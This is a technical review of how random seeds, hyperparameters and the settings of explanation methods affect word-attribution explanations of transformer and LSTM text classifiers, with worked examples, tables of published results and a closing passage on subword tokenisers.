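They also sorted the networks into eight groups by accuracy. In the most accurate groups, hyperparameters had little effect on predictions, because accurate networks tend to agree. The hyperparameters' effects on explanations covered much the same range as in the less accurate groups. The correlation between the two effects rose with accuracy for simple gradients and integrated gradients, but peaked at around 0.5. It fell among the top 1% of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

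Karimi and colleagues then tried to separate the influence hyperparameters have on explanations through the prediction from their remaining influence, by recomputing explanations after shuffling the predictions. As accuracy rose, the explanations moved further from the ideal of depending on hyperparameters only through the prediction. This ideal is open to question, because a faithful method should explain two networks differently if they reach the same label in different ways. The result shows that training choices can change an explanation without changing the prediction, but not that the explanation is wrong.

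The networks were also tiny, with 4,970 parameters each, and even the top 1% on CIFAR-10 had accuracies of 50% to 57%. Text classifiers may behave differently. Studies of text have mostly done the reverse of this experiment, fixing the hyperparameters and varying the seed. Different hyperparameters probably change explanations at least as much as different seeds do, but that is an assumption.

### Text classifiers that differ only in their seed

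Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained convolutional networks and LSTMs with ten seeds each and otherwise identical settings. They explained the predictions using attention, gradients and LIME. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. Accuracy varied much less. On IMDb film reviews, for instance, the convolutional networks averaged 89.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points.

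In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on four pretrained transformers: BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and a smaller "distilled" version of each. The four datasets were financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, full IMDb reviews, and short biographies labelled by profession.

For each combination of encoder and dataset, Zafar and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the initial weights of the classification head, the small set of layers that turns the encoder's output into a label. The two models predicted the same label for between 88% and 98% of the test texts. They compared the two models' explanations only on those texts.

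They took the top 25% of tokens from each explanation and calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either set. In one film-review sentence, each set had six tokens, and only "at" and "yarn" appeared in both. Together, the sets contained ten different tokens, so the similarity was 2/10, or 20%.

These are the averages over all 16 combinations:

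| Method | Overlap between two trained models (%) | Overlap between a trained model and one with an untrained head (%) | Combinations where the two overlaps are within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 68 | 69 | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 | 7 of 16 |
| SHAP (a Shapley method) | 65 | 29 | 0 of 16 |

Jaccard similarity can make agreement look lower than it is. If two sets of equal size share a fraction *s* of their tokens, their similarity is *s*/(2 − *s*). A similarity of 56% means that the models shared roughly 72% of their top tokens, and 65% means roughly 79%. Two random selections of a quarter of the tokens would score about 14%. The explanations overlapped far more than random selections would, but more than a quarter of the tokens that integrated gradients highlighted for one model were missing from its list for the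 other.

*On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) correlated the relevance scores from two fine-tuning runs and found that the initial weights had only a limited effect, though a larger one for longer sentences. This milder result may be compatible with the previous one, because a correlation uses the scores of all the tokens, whereas a top-25% overlap can drop sharply when a few tokens with similar scores change places.

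### Explanations of an untrained classifier

The third column of the table comes from a second test, in which Zafar and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained model's classification head with random ones and left the encoder unchanged. The resulting models classified badly, with an accuracy between 1% and 3% on the biographies, which have 28 classes.

An explanation of what a classifier has learned should be very different when the classifier's head is untrained. SHAP explanations did change, with their overlap falling from 65% to 29%. With simple gradients, a trained model's explanations overlapped about as much with those from the untrained head as with those from another trained model. Much of what simple gradients highlight must therefore come from the encoder and the text, which the models shared, and little from what the head had learned about the task. Two models can thus have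 similar explanations for reasons unrelated to the task.

The SHAP average includes an unusual case, RoBERTa on IMDb, where the untrained head seems to have predicted the same class for every input and the overlap was 85%. Without this case, the average would be 25%.

Zafar and colleagues also measured infidelity, the percentage of tokens they had to remove, starting with the highest-scored, before the predicted label changed. Lower is better. For BERT on the biographies, SHAP had an infidelity of 15% with the trained model and 9% with the untrained head. But the untrained classifier changes its prediction easily, whichever tokens are missing. Removing tokens in random order changed its label after 25% of tokens, compared with 51% for the trained model. Its lower infidelity is therefore not enough to show that SHAP explains it more faithfully. For this reason, they recommend measuring an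 untrained model as a baseline before using a faithfulness score.

### Similar accuracy but different infidelity

Encoders with similar accuracy could have very different infidelity, as these results for SHAP show:

| Encoder | IMDb accuracy | IMDb infidelity (%) | Headlines accuracy | Headlines infidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.92 | 10 | 0.83 | 60 |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 | 19 | 0.85 | 54 |
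| DistilBERT | 0.93 | 11 | 0.82 | 52 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.94 | 13 | 0.84 | 43 |

BERT has the lowest infidelity on IMDb and the highest on the headlines, so neither dataset alone could support a general claim about which encoder is easiest to explain. On the biographies, all four encoders have an infidelity of 14% or 15%.

The encoders also used different tokenisers. BERT and DistilBERT used WordPiece, while the two RoBERTa models used byte-pair encoding. Infidelity is a percentage of tokens, so it can change with how the tokeniser splits the text.

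Different random seeds could also explain the gap between 10% and 19% infidelity on IMDb. Zafar and colleagues report infidelity for only one trained model per encoder, so we do not know whether two BERT models trained with different seeds would differ as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five seeds of encoder A give infidelities of 10, 12, 13, 17 and 18, and five seeds of encoder B give 12, 14, 15, 19 and 20. A study that trained one model of each might report 10 for A and 19 for B, or 18 for A and 12 for B. The means are 14 and 16, and the standard error of the difference is 2.1, so these runs give no good evidence that either encoder is easier to explain.

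### Building a set of equivalent models

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) studied this variation with many more models in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*. They trained 200 models by fine-tuning CamemBERT, a French transformer with 110 million parameters, to tell opinion pieces from news reports. All the models used the same 8,000 articles and hyperparameters, but each had a different seed, which controlled the initial weights of the classification head, the order of the training texts and the neurons that dropout switched off.

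To check whether a set of models was equivalent, meaning that their accuracies did not differ significantly, they compared the set's best accuracy *a* with its worst accuracy *b* on *n* test texts:

$$
z=\frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}},\qquad p=\frac{a+b}{2}.
$$

The 200 models ranged from 93.1% to 96.6% accuracy on 1,000 test articles. This gives *z* = 5.01, and a *z* above 1.96 counts as a significant difference, so the models were not all equivalent. The 100 most accurate ranged from 95.4% to 96.6%, which gives *z* = 1.94, just below the threshold.

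This formula is stricter than the usual test for two independent samples, which allows for sampling error in both accuracies and would give 1.37. Bogaert and colleagues point out that with a larger test set, they would have to train more models to find 100 equivalent ones.

They explained the predictions using relevance propagation and compared explanations only for texts to which the models gave the same label. Among the 100 most accurate models, the correlation between different models' explanations was about 0.15 for one short news text and 0.42 for another, where 1 means identical explanations and 0 means unrelated ones. In another article, three models trained with different seeds all predicted the correct class, but the explanations for two of them highlighted mainly punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the explanation for the third highlighted the political actors,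 such as "parties" and "government".

The researchers argue that showing a user the explanation from only one of these models is partly arbitrary, since the models' accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the proportion of adjectives. Its training always converges to the same solution, so its explanations do not vary, but it was only 88.9% accurate.

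Training a set of this size is practical for models like CamemBERT. The Louvain group needed about four minutes per epoch on one graphics processor and trained each model for two epochs, so 200 models would take roughly 27 hours. A model with billions of parameters would need far more computing time.

### Correlation with the mean explanation

Comparing every pair of models becomes slow as the set grows, since 100 models make 4,950 pairs. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, proposed comparing each explanation with an average instead. For one text, the calculation has four steps:

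1. Explain the prediction of each of the *m* equivalent models, so that every word has *m* relevance scores.
2. Set one model's explanation aside and average the other *m* − 1, word by word.
3. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the explanation set aside and this average.
4. Repeat for every model, then average the *m* correlations.

Suppose that three equivalent models classify "the ending was unconvincing" as negative and receive these invented scores:

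| Model | the | ending | was | unconvincing | Correlation with the mean of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

For model 1, the mean of the other two explanations is 0.10, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.40, and the model's own scores correlate with this mean at 0.66. The three correlations average 0.58. Step 2 leaves out the model's own explanation because a mean that included it would automatically correlate with it.

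The result is usually higher than the average correlation between pairs of models, which is 0.45 in this example, because averaging cancels out some of the differences between individual explanations. If every pair among 100 explanations had a correlation of 0.15, each would have a correlation of about 0.38 with the mean of the others, and a pairwise correlation of 0.42 would become 0.64. A reader therefore cannot compare the 2023 correlations directly with later figures from the same group.

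To obtain a confidence interval, Bogaert and colleagues apply the inverse hyperbolic tangent to each correlation, which brings their distribution closer to normal. They average the transformed values, add and subtract two standard errors, and transform the limits back. In the example, the interval would be centred on 0.67 rather than 0.58, so a study should state which average it reports.

Their earlier measure was a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the variance of the mean scores across words by the average variance of each word's score across models. They found that two sets of explanations could have the same ratio even when the models ranked the words alike in only one set. Correlation detects this difference, but it doesn't change if every score in one explanation rises by the same amount. The researchers therefore also recommend drawing a box plot of each word's scores to show which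 words cause the variation.

One version of the measure, designed for short explanations, keeps only the *k* highest scores in each explanation and sets the rest to zero. This version suits studies in which users see only a few highlighted words.

### What affects the amount of variation

Explanations clearly vary more between models when researchers train the whole model rather than only its classification head. Bogaert and colleagues compared fully fine-tuned CamemBERT models with models whose encoder they had frozen, so that only the classification head learned. For a text of 51 words, they took the seven highest-scored words from each of 100 models. These included only ten different words across the frozen models, but most of the words in the text across the fine-tuned models.

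This may affect comparisons between architectures. In Zafar and colleagues' study, the overlap for integrated gradients averaged 74% for DistilBERT, the smaller model, and only 40% for RoBERTa. Some of this difference in stability could come from tuning rather than architecture. Their hyperparameter search also covered whether to train the last two layers of the encoder or none of them, and they do not report which option was selected for each encoder.

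In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) tested the influence of word order, class and task. They trained 200 models for each dataset, kept an equivalent subset and measured the correlation with the mean explanation.

To test the effect of word order, the researchers built 10,000 ten-word sentences in which the name "John" marked one class and "James" the other. Every model in the subset classified the test sentences perfectly, and the explanations were almost identical across seeds, with nearly all the relevance on the name. When they shuffled the words in each sentence and trained new models, the explanations became slightly less stable. The drop in stability was significant for all but one of the texts they compared.

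To test the influence of the class, they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. Relevance propagation can score only words that are present, so it had nothing obvious to highlight in these sentences. The correlation fell to around 0.7 for this class. The models still agreed more than one might expect, apparently because the explanations tended to highlight words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. Explanations can therefore be stable because they favour certain positions, while revealing little about the evidence for a label. Explanations from models with untrained heads also overlapped for reasons that had little to do with the task.

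The largest difference in the stability of explanations was between tasks, with a significant difference between a classifier of scientific abstracts (astrophysics or mathematics) and the classifier of French news and opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary of the abstracts separates the classes more clearly. However, the abstracts were also in English and less than half as long on average, and the researchers used RoBERTa for them and CamemBERT for the French articles, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of vocabulary, language, length and model.

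A researcher should measure the variation in explanations separately for each class and dataset, using the same texts for every architecture. If one architecture predicts "news" more often and another predicts "opinion" more often, comparing all their explanations together would mix the effect of the class with the effect of the architecture.

### Comparing models with people

People also disagree about which words matter. *Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 CamemBERT models with human annotators on ten excerpts from French-language newspapers and news sites. Each excerpt had 41 or 42 annotators, who classified it as news or opinion and highlighted the words behind their choice, using three colours for levels of importance.

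Annotators agreed with one another on the most important word more than the models did. When the comparison included every word, the models agreed with one another about as much as the annotators did, and more on some texts. Annotators usually highlighted only a few long passages, while relevance propagation spread its scores over many separate words.

People agreed somewhat more about opinion pieces than about news, perhaps because opinion pieces contain obvious signs of the writer's attitude. The models' explanations agreed more on news. When the explanations included most words, their correlation with the mean was 0.6 to 0.8 for news and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion.

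The format of the explanations also affected the result. The annotators chose from four levels, counting words left blank as one, while the models' scores were continuous. When the researchers rounded the models' scores to four levels, agreement on the top word rose and agreement over all words fell, which brought the models closer to the human pattern. Bogaert and colleagues warn that rounding creates ties, which can inflate a correlation without any real change in the explanations. A study should use the same number of levels for everything it compares.

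Ten excerpts are too few to show whether models generally vary more than people. The researchers also chose them from 16 excerpts on whose label all the student annotators agreed, so harder texts might have produced more human disagreement. The experiment does show that some variation is normal even when everyone agrees on the label, so it would be unreasonable to demand identical explanations from equivalent models.

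### Why equivalent models get different explanations

Explanations may differ between models because the explanation method is noisy, the text contains more evidence than a model needs, or the models make their predictions in different ways. These causes can occur together, and they have different implications for averaging explanations over models.

Random noise in the explanation method is the easiest source of variation to test for. A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes a check in which the researcher explains the same prediction of the same model several times. Only methods with a random component need this check, such as SHAP, which usually estimates its scores from a random sample of word combinations. *More Than Words* (2021), a study of attributions for whole sentences, repeated its calculations ten times. The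 highest-ranked sentences overlapped more from run to run than the highest-ranked tokens did, by 5 to 22 percentage points. Overlap cannot exceed 100%, so the token rankings must have changed between runs.

The same check can show how much of the variation between models is noise. Suppose a word's score has a standard deviation of 0.03 over repeated runs on one model and 0.10 over single runs on different models. The variances are 0.0009 and 0.0100, so noise accounts for 9% of the variation. Averaging repeated runs on the same model reduces this noise. Averaging over models would also reduce it, but would hide any real differences between them.

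Random sampling cannot explain most of the results above. Relevance propagation gives the same scores every time for a given model and text, so the variation among the CamemBERT models must come from their weights. Integrated gradients is also deterministic when its settings are fixed, and it had the lowest overlap in Zafar and colleagues' comparison. However, a deterministic method may still be oversensitive, reacting strongly to small differences in weights that hardly affect how the model behaves.

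Zafar and colleagues suggest redundant evidence as a cause. If a review praises a film in five places, a model might reach the right label from any two of them. This fits Loncour and colleagues' results on artificial sentences, where explanations were almost identical when a single name was the only evidence. *More Than Words* used SHAP to explain pairs of functionally equivalent BERT models on IMDb, and the top quarter of sentences was identical in 53% of cases. This sentence-level agreement also fits, since two explanations may highlight different words of praise in the same sentence and still rank that sentence as important.

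When redundancy is the cause, an explanation averaged over models usefully surveys the evidence in the text, but it will be longer than any single explanation. In the 2023 Louvain study, every token in the two short texts received some relevance from at least one of the 100 models. The average is also a poor guide to any one model, which may ignore many of the words.

The models may also use different evidence, as they seem to have done for one opinion piece in the 2026 comparison. All 42 annotators called it opinion, but 57 of the 100 models classified it as news. The explanations for those 57 models emphasised a quotation and the verb that introduced it, while those for the other 43 emphasised words that express a judgement. The two groups' highest-scored words barely overlapped. However, these models disagreed on the label, so the example is weaker evidence about models that agree. Bogaert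 and colleagues also looked for clusters of similar explanations among equivalent models and found no clear ones.

If models rely on different words, a mean explanation can be misleading. Suppose half the models rely entirely on "unconvincing" and the other half entirely on "ending". The mean gives each word half the relevance, which describes none of the models. An organisation that has deployed one model should explain that model, and might add how often explanations of equivalent models highlight the same words.

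When two models highlight different words, a removal test can help show whether they rely on different evidence or the words are redundant. The researcher tests each model twice on the same text, once without the words highlighted for that model and once without the same number of words highlighted for the other. If each model's output falls much further without its own highlighted words, the two probably rely on different evidence. If both sets have a similar effect on both models, the words are interchangeable and the choice between them may be arbitrary. The researcher should repeat the test on many texts.

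Another option is to make training less variable. Madhyastha and Jain averaged a model's weights over every training step, which reduced the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds by 72% on average. An explanation of the resulting model describes an actual classifier, which a mean explanation does not. But weight averaging is also a training choice, and it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on one medical dataset from 87.4% to 85.9%. A fair study would therefore have to apply it to every classifier.

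When comparing architectures, averaging faithfulness scores is safer than averaging explanations. The researcher explains each model separately, scores each explanation on the model it came from, and then compares the scores between architectures. This works whether the explanations vary because of noise, redundancy or different reasoning. The researcher can also check whether the gap between architectures is larger than the spread across seeds within each one.

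## Setting the explanation methods' own parameters

Explanation methods have settings too, and one method may beat another only because a researcher adjusted it more carefully. LIME, for example, tests the classifier on altered copies of a text, and the researcher chooses how many. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compared explanation methods on a BERT classifier of IMDb film reviews, where two tokens, known in advance, decided each review's label. With 100 altered copies of each review, 44% of the tokens in LIME's top two were correct, against 61% for the best version of integrated gradients. With 1,000 copies, LIME reached 70% and overtook it.

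They knew the right answer because they had inserted two artificial tokens into some of the training texts and made the label depend on the tokens' order. In other versions, a single token decided the label, or a token counted only if another one appeared in the same text. The resulting classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts with inserted tokens, while classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. Each result comes from one trained model and one run, so small differences may be noise.

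The best method also depended on the classifier. These are the shares of planted tokens found in short film-review sentences (the SST2 dataset) when token order decided the label:

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 0.51 | 1.00 |

A researcher who used only the first method would conclude that the LSTM is easier to explain, and one who used only the second would conclude the opposite.

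### The baseline and steps of integrated gradients

Integrated gradients needs a reference input, or baseline, and a number of steps *m*. If *x*ᵢ is the embedding of token *i* and *b*ᵢ its baseline, the token's score is

$$
\phi_i=(x_i-b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right).
$$

With enough steps, the scores of all the tokens add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), a property called completeness. The baseline therefore determines which change in output the explanation accounts for.

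*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, recommends checking that the model's output at the baseline is near zero, and suggests an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), integrated gradients highlighted no clear pattern, and the researchers suspected that the zero baseline was the cause. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for using the mask token as the baseline instead of the padding token. The padding embedding is untrained and may happen to lie close to a real word, whereas the model has learned to treat the mask token as a stand-in for any word.

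Text length also affects whether a baseline is neutral. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports a model output of 0.05 for a baseline of mask tokens and 0.80 for one of padding tokens at a maximum length of 25. At a length of one, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so neither baseline was neutral. Researchers should run the check at the text lengths used in their study.

For BERT, Bastings and colleagues found large differences between baselines:

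| Baseline | SST2, one token | SST2, ordered pair | IMDb, one token | IMDb, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Mask token | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Padding token | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The padding token was the best baseline in one test and the worst in the other three. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference. With the zero baseline, BERT's results matched those of the gradient multiplied by the input in all nine tests, so using 1,000 steps found no more planted tokens than computing a single gradient.

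Completeness gives a simple test of whether the number of steps is high enough. Suppose the model's output is 2.0 for a text and 0.1 for the baseline. The scores should add up to 1.9. If they add up to 1.6 with 20 steps and 1.88 with 100, 20 steps are too few. But passing this test only shows that the sum is accurate, which it can be even when the baseline is unsuitable.

Not every classifier has a mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the token as a baseline for a model that was trained with it throughout, and notes that autoregressive models, which predict the next token, have no such trained baseline. For these models, zero embeddings and padding tokens are unlike any training input. A study that compares BERT with an autoregressive classifier therefore cannot give both an equally natural baseline, and should report results for several baselines.

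### Sampling in LIME and KernelSHAP

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out how the default version of LIME explains a text with *d* distinct words:

1. Draw a random number *s* between 1 and *d*, choose *s* of the words at random, and delete every occurrence of them.
2. Record the model's output for the altered copy.
3. Repeat until there are 5,000 copies.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies with fewer deletions. The coefficients are the words' scores.

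A setting called the kernel width, ν, controls the weights. A copy that has lost a share *t* of its words gets the weight

$$
\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right).
$$

The default width is 0.25, although the software multiplies distances by 100 and so lists it as 25. These are the weights for three widths:

| Share of words deleted | ν = 0.05 | ν = 0.25 | ν = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
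| 10% | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 50% | Almost 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 90% | Almost 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

With a width of 0.05, LIME describes how the model responds to small deletions and gives almost no weight to copies of the text with more words removed. With a larger width, it averages over much larger deletions. The resulting scores can differ in sign, as in one Yelp review where the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. But in another experiment, on a small decision tree, changing the width from 0.05 to 0.35 hardly altered the scores and left their order the same. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

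They also proved that the scores settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. The proof does little to help choose that number, because its guarantee at the default width requires more than 10⁶⁹ copies. In practice, 5,000 copies were enough to bring the scores close to the predicted values on reviews of about 30 distinct words, while 50 copies gave scores that varied widely. These experiments used decision trees and linear models, for which LIME picked out the right words, but neural classifiers may need more copies.

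To test convergence, a researcher can run LIME several times with different random seeds and increase the number of copies until the runs agree on the top words. The sampling error falls roughly with the square root of the number of copies, so if the standard deviation of a word's score between runs is 0.04 with 1,000 copies, it should be about 0.02 with 4,000. The test should include the longest texts, because they have the most words to score. Agreement between runs does not show that the width is right, because the width affects the values the scores converge to.

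LIME's users must also decide what to put in place of a missing word. Bastings and colleagues compared BERT's mask token with its token for unknown words, using 3,000 copies. The unknown-word token gave the same or better results in eight of nine tests. The largest gap was in the SST2 test where one planted token mattered only if another was present. LIME found 88% of the planted tokens there with the unknown-word token and 62% with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token did better because it appeared during fine-tuning and the mask token did not. Deleting the words was worse on average than using either token. For integrated gradients, however, the mask token was usually the best choice they tried, so using one replacement throughout a study may put one of the methods at a disadvantage.

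KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, fits a similar linear model to altered copies, but the Shapley formula fixes the weights, so there is no width to choose. The number of copies and the replacement token still matter. A text of 20 words has more than a million possible combinations of present and missing words. KernelSHAP usually forces its scores to add up to the correct total, so they can pass the completeness test even when the sample is too small. Comparing scores across repeated runs can show whether it was large enough.

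### Turning gradients into scores

The way a researcher combines a token's gradient values into one score can change how tokens rank. Suppose one token has the gradient (0.5, −0.5, 0.1) and another has (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The second token ranks higher by mean (0.10 against 0.03), but the first ranks higher by L2 norm (0.71 against 0.17), because positive and negative values cancel in a mean but not in a norm.

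In all nine tests on BERT, the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) and the L2 norm found between 87% and 100% of the planted tokens. The mean found between 34% and 46%. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who took the mean, had found single planted tokens in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time. However, the norms are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word counts for or against the label.

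Researchers also choose whether to explain the probability *p* or the logit *f*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. For a classifier with two classes and one logit, the gradients are related by

$$
\nabla p=p(1-p)\,\nabla f.
$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for every token in a text, so it cannot change the ranking from a simple gradient. For integrated gradients, the factor changes at every step along the path, from 0.25 where the probability is 0.5 to about 0.01 where it is 0.99, so the part of the path where the probability is near 0.5 dominates the explanation. Consistent with this, switching from logits to probabilities in the experiments affected only integrated gradients among the gradient-based methods. With the mask baseline, the switch cut the share of single tokens found in toxic comments from 69% to 27%.

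With more than two classes, the gradient of a probability also depends on the logits of the other classes, so even a simple gradient may rank the tokens differently for a probability than for a logit. More computation will not settle which norm or output type to use, because neither choice is a matter of convergence. Computing a second version of the explanation takes little computation, and researchers can report how often the top tokens change.

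### Defaults in an explanation library

Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *INTERPRETO*, introduced an open-source Python library with ten attribution methods for language models. In their example, a user creates a LIME explainer by naming only a model and a tokeniser. That user has accepted the library's number of copies, kernel width and replacement token, as well as these general defaults:

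| Choice | Default | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of explanation | Word | The library scores whole words instead of subwords |
| Gradient methods | Multiply the gradient by the input | Scores may differ greatly from gradient norms |
| Output to explain | Logit | Scores may differ from those for probabilities |

Each default has a reason. For example, Interpreto uses logits because a change in one class's probability affects the others. But the version of LIME that Mardaoui and Garreau analysed explains probabilities, so its scores may differ from those of Interpreto's LIME. The default for gradient methods could matter even more. On BERT, multiplying the gradient by the input found between 29% and 59% of the planted tokens, far fewer than the norms did.

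Poché and colleagues estimate that an attribution typically takes 10 to 100 predictions or 5 to 20 gradients. This estimate is for attribution methods in general, but it is far below the 5,000 predictions that LIME originally used. A paper that uses LIME with default settings should therefore name the library and version, and preferably list the values.

### Which settings change a ranking

The most systematic study of these settings concerns images. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) explained the predictions of four classifiers for 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four had labelled correctly. Two were standard networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and two were "robust" versions, trained to resist small adversarial changes to the pixels. The researchers changed one setting at a time and measured how similar the explanations remained, on a scale where 1 means identical.

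| Method and setting | GoogLeNet | ResNet | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, number of noisy copies | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sliding patch, size of the patch | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The sliding patch covers one square of the image at a time, and Meaningful Perturbation learns which area to blur.

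LIME's explanation of a single image thus changed considerably with the seed, but its average accuracy over all the images hardly changed, because random errors largely cancel out. The number of segments into which LIME divided each image affected the average much more. For one accuracy measure, which adds the highest-scored pixels to a blank image, the standard deviation was 130 times as large when the number of segments varied as when the seed varied.

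An unlucky seed is therefore fairly unlikely to distort a ranking of methods by average score, but a poor choice of segments can. In text, the baseline, the replacement token and the way of combining gradients probably behave like the number of segments, since each affects every explanation in the study. Using too few copies in LIME can also lower the average, because noise pushes the right words out of the top positions in many texts.

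The results also show why each classifier needs its own convergence test. Meaningful Perturbation settled after about ten steps on the robust ResNet, but its explanations for the standard network kept fluctuating long after that. If a researcher had stopped both runs early, some of the difference between the explanations would have come from unfinished computation. Bansal and colleagues did not test text classifiers, but the problem is not specific to images.

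### Choosing settings without favouring a method

Researchers bias the comparison in two ways if they try several settings for each method, keep those with the best faithfulness score, and then rank the methods by the same score.

A method with more settings to try can score higher by luck. Suppose a method has 12 possible settings, all with a true comprehensiveness of 0.30, and that measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best of the 12 will score about 0.333 on average. A rival with only one setting and a true score of 0.32 would usually score lower.

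The other bias would remain even with perfect measurement. A method scores well on comprehensiveness if it predicts the effect of removing words in a particular way, so tuning on comprehensiveness selects settings that imitate that removal. The method in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* imitates it closely, because each word's baseline is the original text with only that word masked. By completeness, the word's score then equals the model's output for the full text minus its output with that word masked, apart from any rescaling. The paper evaluates methods by masking the 20% of words with the highest or lowest scores. This test gives an advantage to a method that measures the effect of masking one word, although masking is a reasonable way to define importance.

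Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, compared explanation methods on images of damaged grain and found that the ranking changed with the metric. The metrics also had their own settings, such as the colour that replaces a removed pixel. Tětková and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be tuned automatically, because no single metric measures overall quality. They combined the results of several metrics into one ranking. This reduces dependence on any one metric, but methods that imitate removal will still have an advantage if most of the metrics remove parts of the input.

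Researchers who compare methods on text have four main remedies:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Declare fixed settings in advance | Searching for a favourable result | Settings that suit one method or classifier better |
| Choose settings on separate validation texts | Scores inflated by luck | Settings that imitate the metric |
| Allow equal numbers of model calls | An advantage from more computation | Poor baselines, replacement tokens and norms |
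| Report the whole range of settings | Selective reporting | Disagreement over which settings to include |

Fixing the settings in advance is the simplest approach, but its results depend on how well the settings were justified. For example, someone who followed the original advice on integrated gradients would have chosen a zero baseline and obtained poor results on BERT.

Validation texts are more useful if the researcher also chooses the settings with a different kind of test. One option is to plant tokens in the texts, which gives a known answer without removing any words. The test should include combinations of tokens. For the LSTM, multiplying the gradient by the input found every planted token in IMDb reviews when tokens were planted singly, but only 35% when a second token had to be present. The test also requires training a new classifier on the altered data, and the best settings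 for that classifier may not be the best for the original.

Giving every method the same number of model calls is fair to methods that sample, but a simple gradient needs only one call and cannot use the rest. A gradient also takes roughly three times as much computation as a prediction, because it requires a backward pass. Plotting each method's score against the computation used is more informative. As with classifiers compared on unequal budgets, if the method that used less computation wins, the budget was not the reason. On BERT, the L2 norm of a single gradient did better than LIME with 3,000 copies in seven of nine tests, tied in one and lost the other by one percentage point.

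Reporting the range shows how much depends on the settings. For BERT on SST2 with an ordered pair, these were the lowest and highest shares of planted tokens found among the settings in Bastings and colleagues' main results:

| Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The gradient is the best of the three methods when it uses a norm, but worse than LIME when it uses a mean. Which method a study should recommend depends on whether its readers will know to choose the norm.

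## Choosing preprocessing and tokenisation for each classifier

An explanation method can score only the text that reaches the classifier after cleaning and tokenisation, even if its settings are well chosen. Both steps can also change the classifier's accuracy, sometimes by enough to reverse a ranking of architectures.

### How subword tokenisers build a vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent units until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer has chosen. Suppose a corpus contains "kind" six times, "undone" five times and "unkind" four times. The letters "n" and "d" are adjacent in all 15 words, so BPE merges them first. Two more merges produce "kind". BPE then splits "undone" into "u", "nd", "o", "n" and "e". The fragment "nd" crosses the boundary between "un" and "done" because the merges depend on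 frequency, not meaning. To split a new word, BPE applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

WordPiece, which BERT uses, merges the pair that most increases the likelihood of the training text. In effect, it scores each pair by dividing the pair's count by the product of its two parts' counts. The pair "nd" scores 15 / (24 × 15) = 0.04. The letters "k" and "i" occur ten times each and always together, so they score 10 / (10 × 10) = 0.10, and WordPiece merges them first. To split a new word, it takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the remainder.

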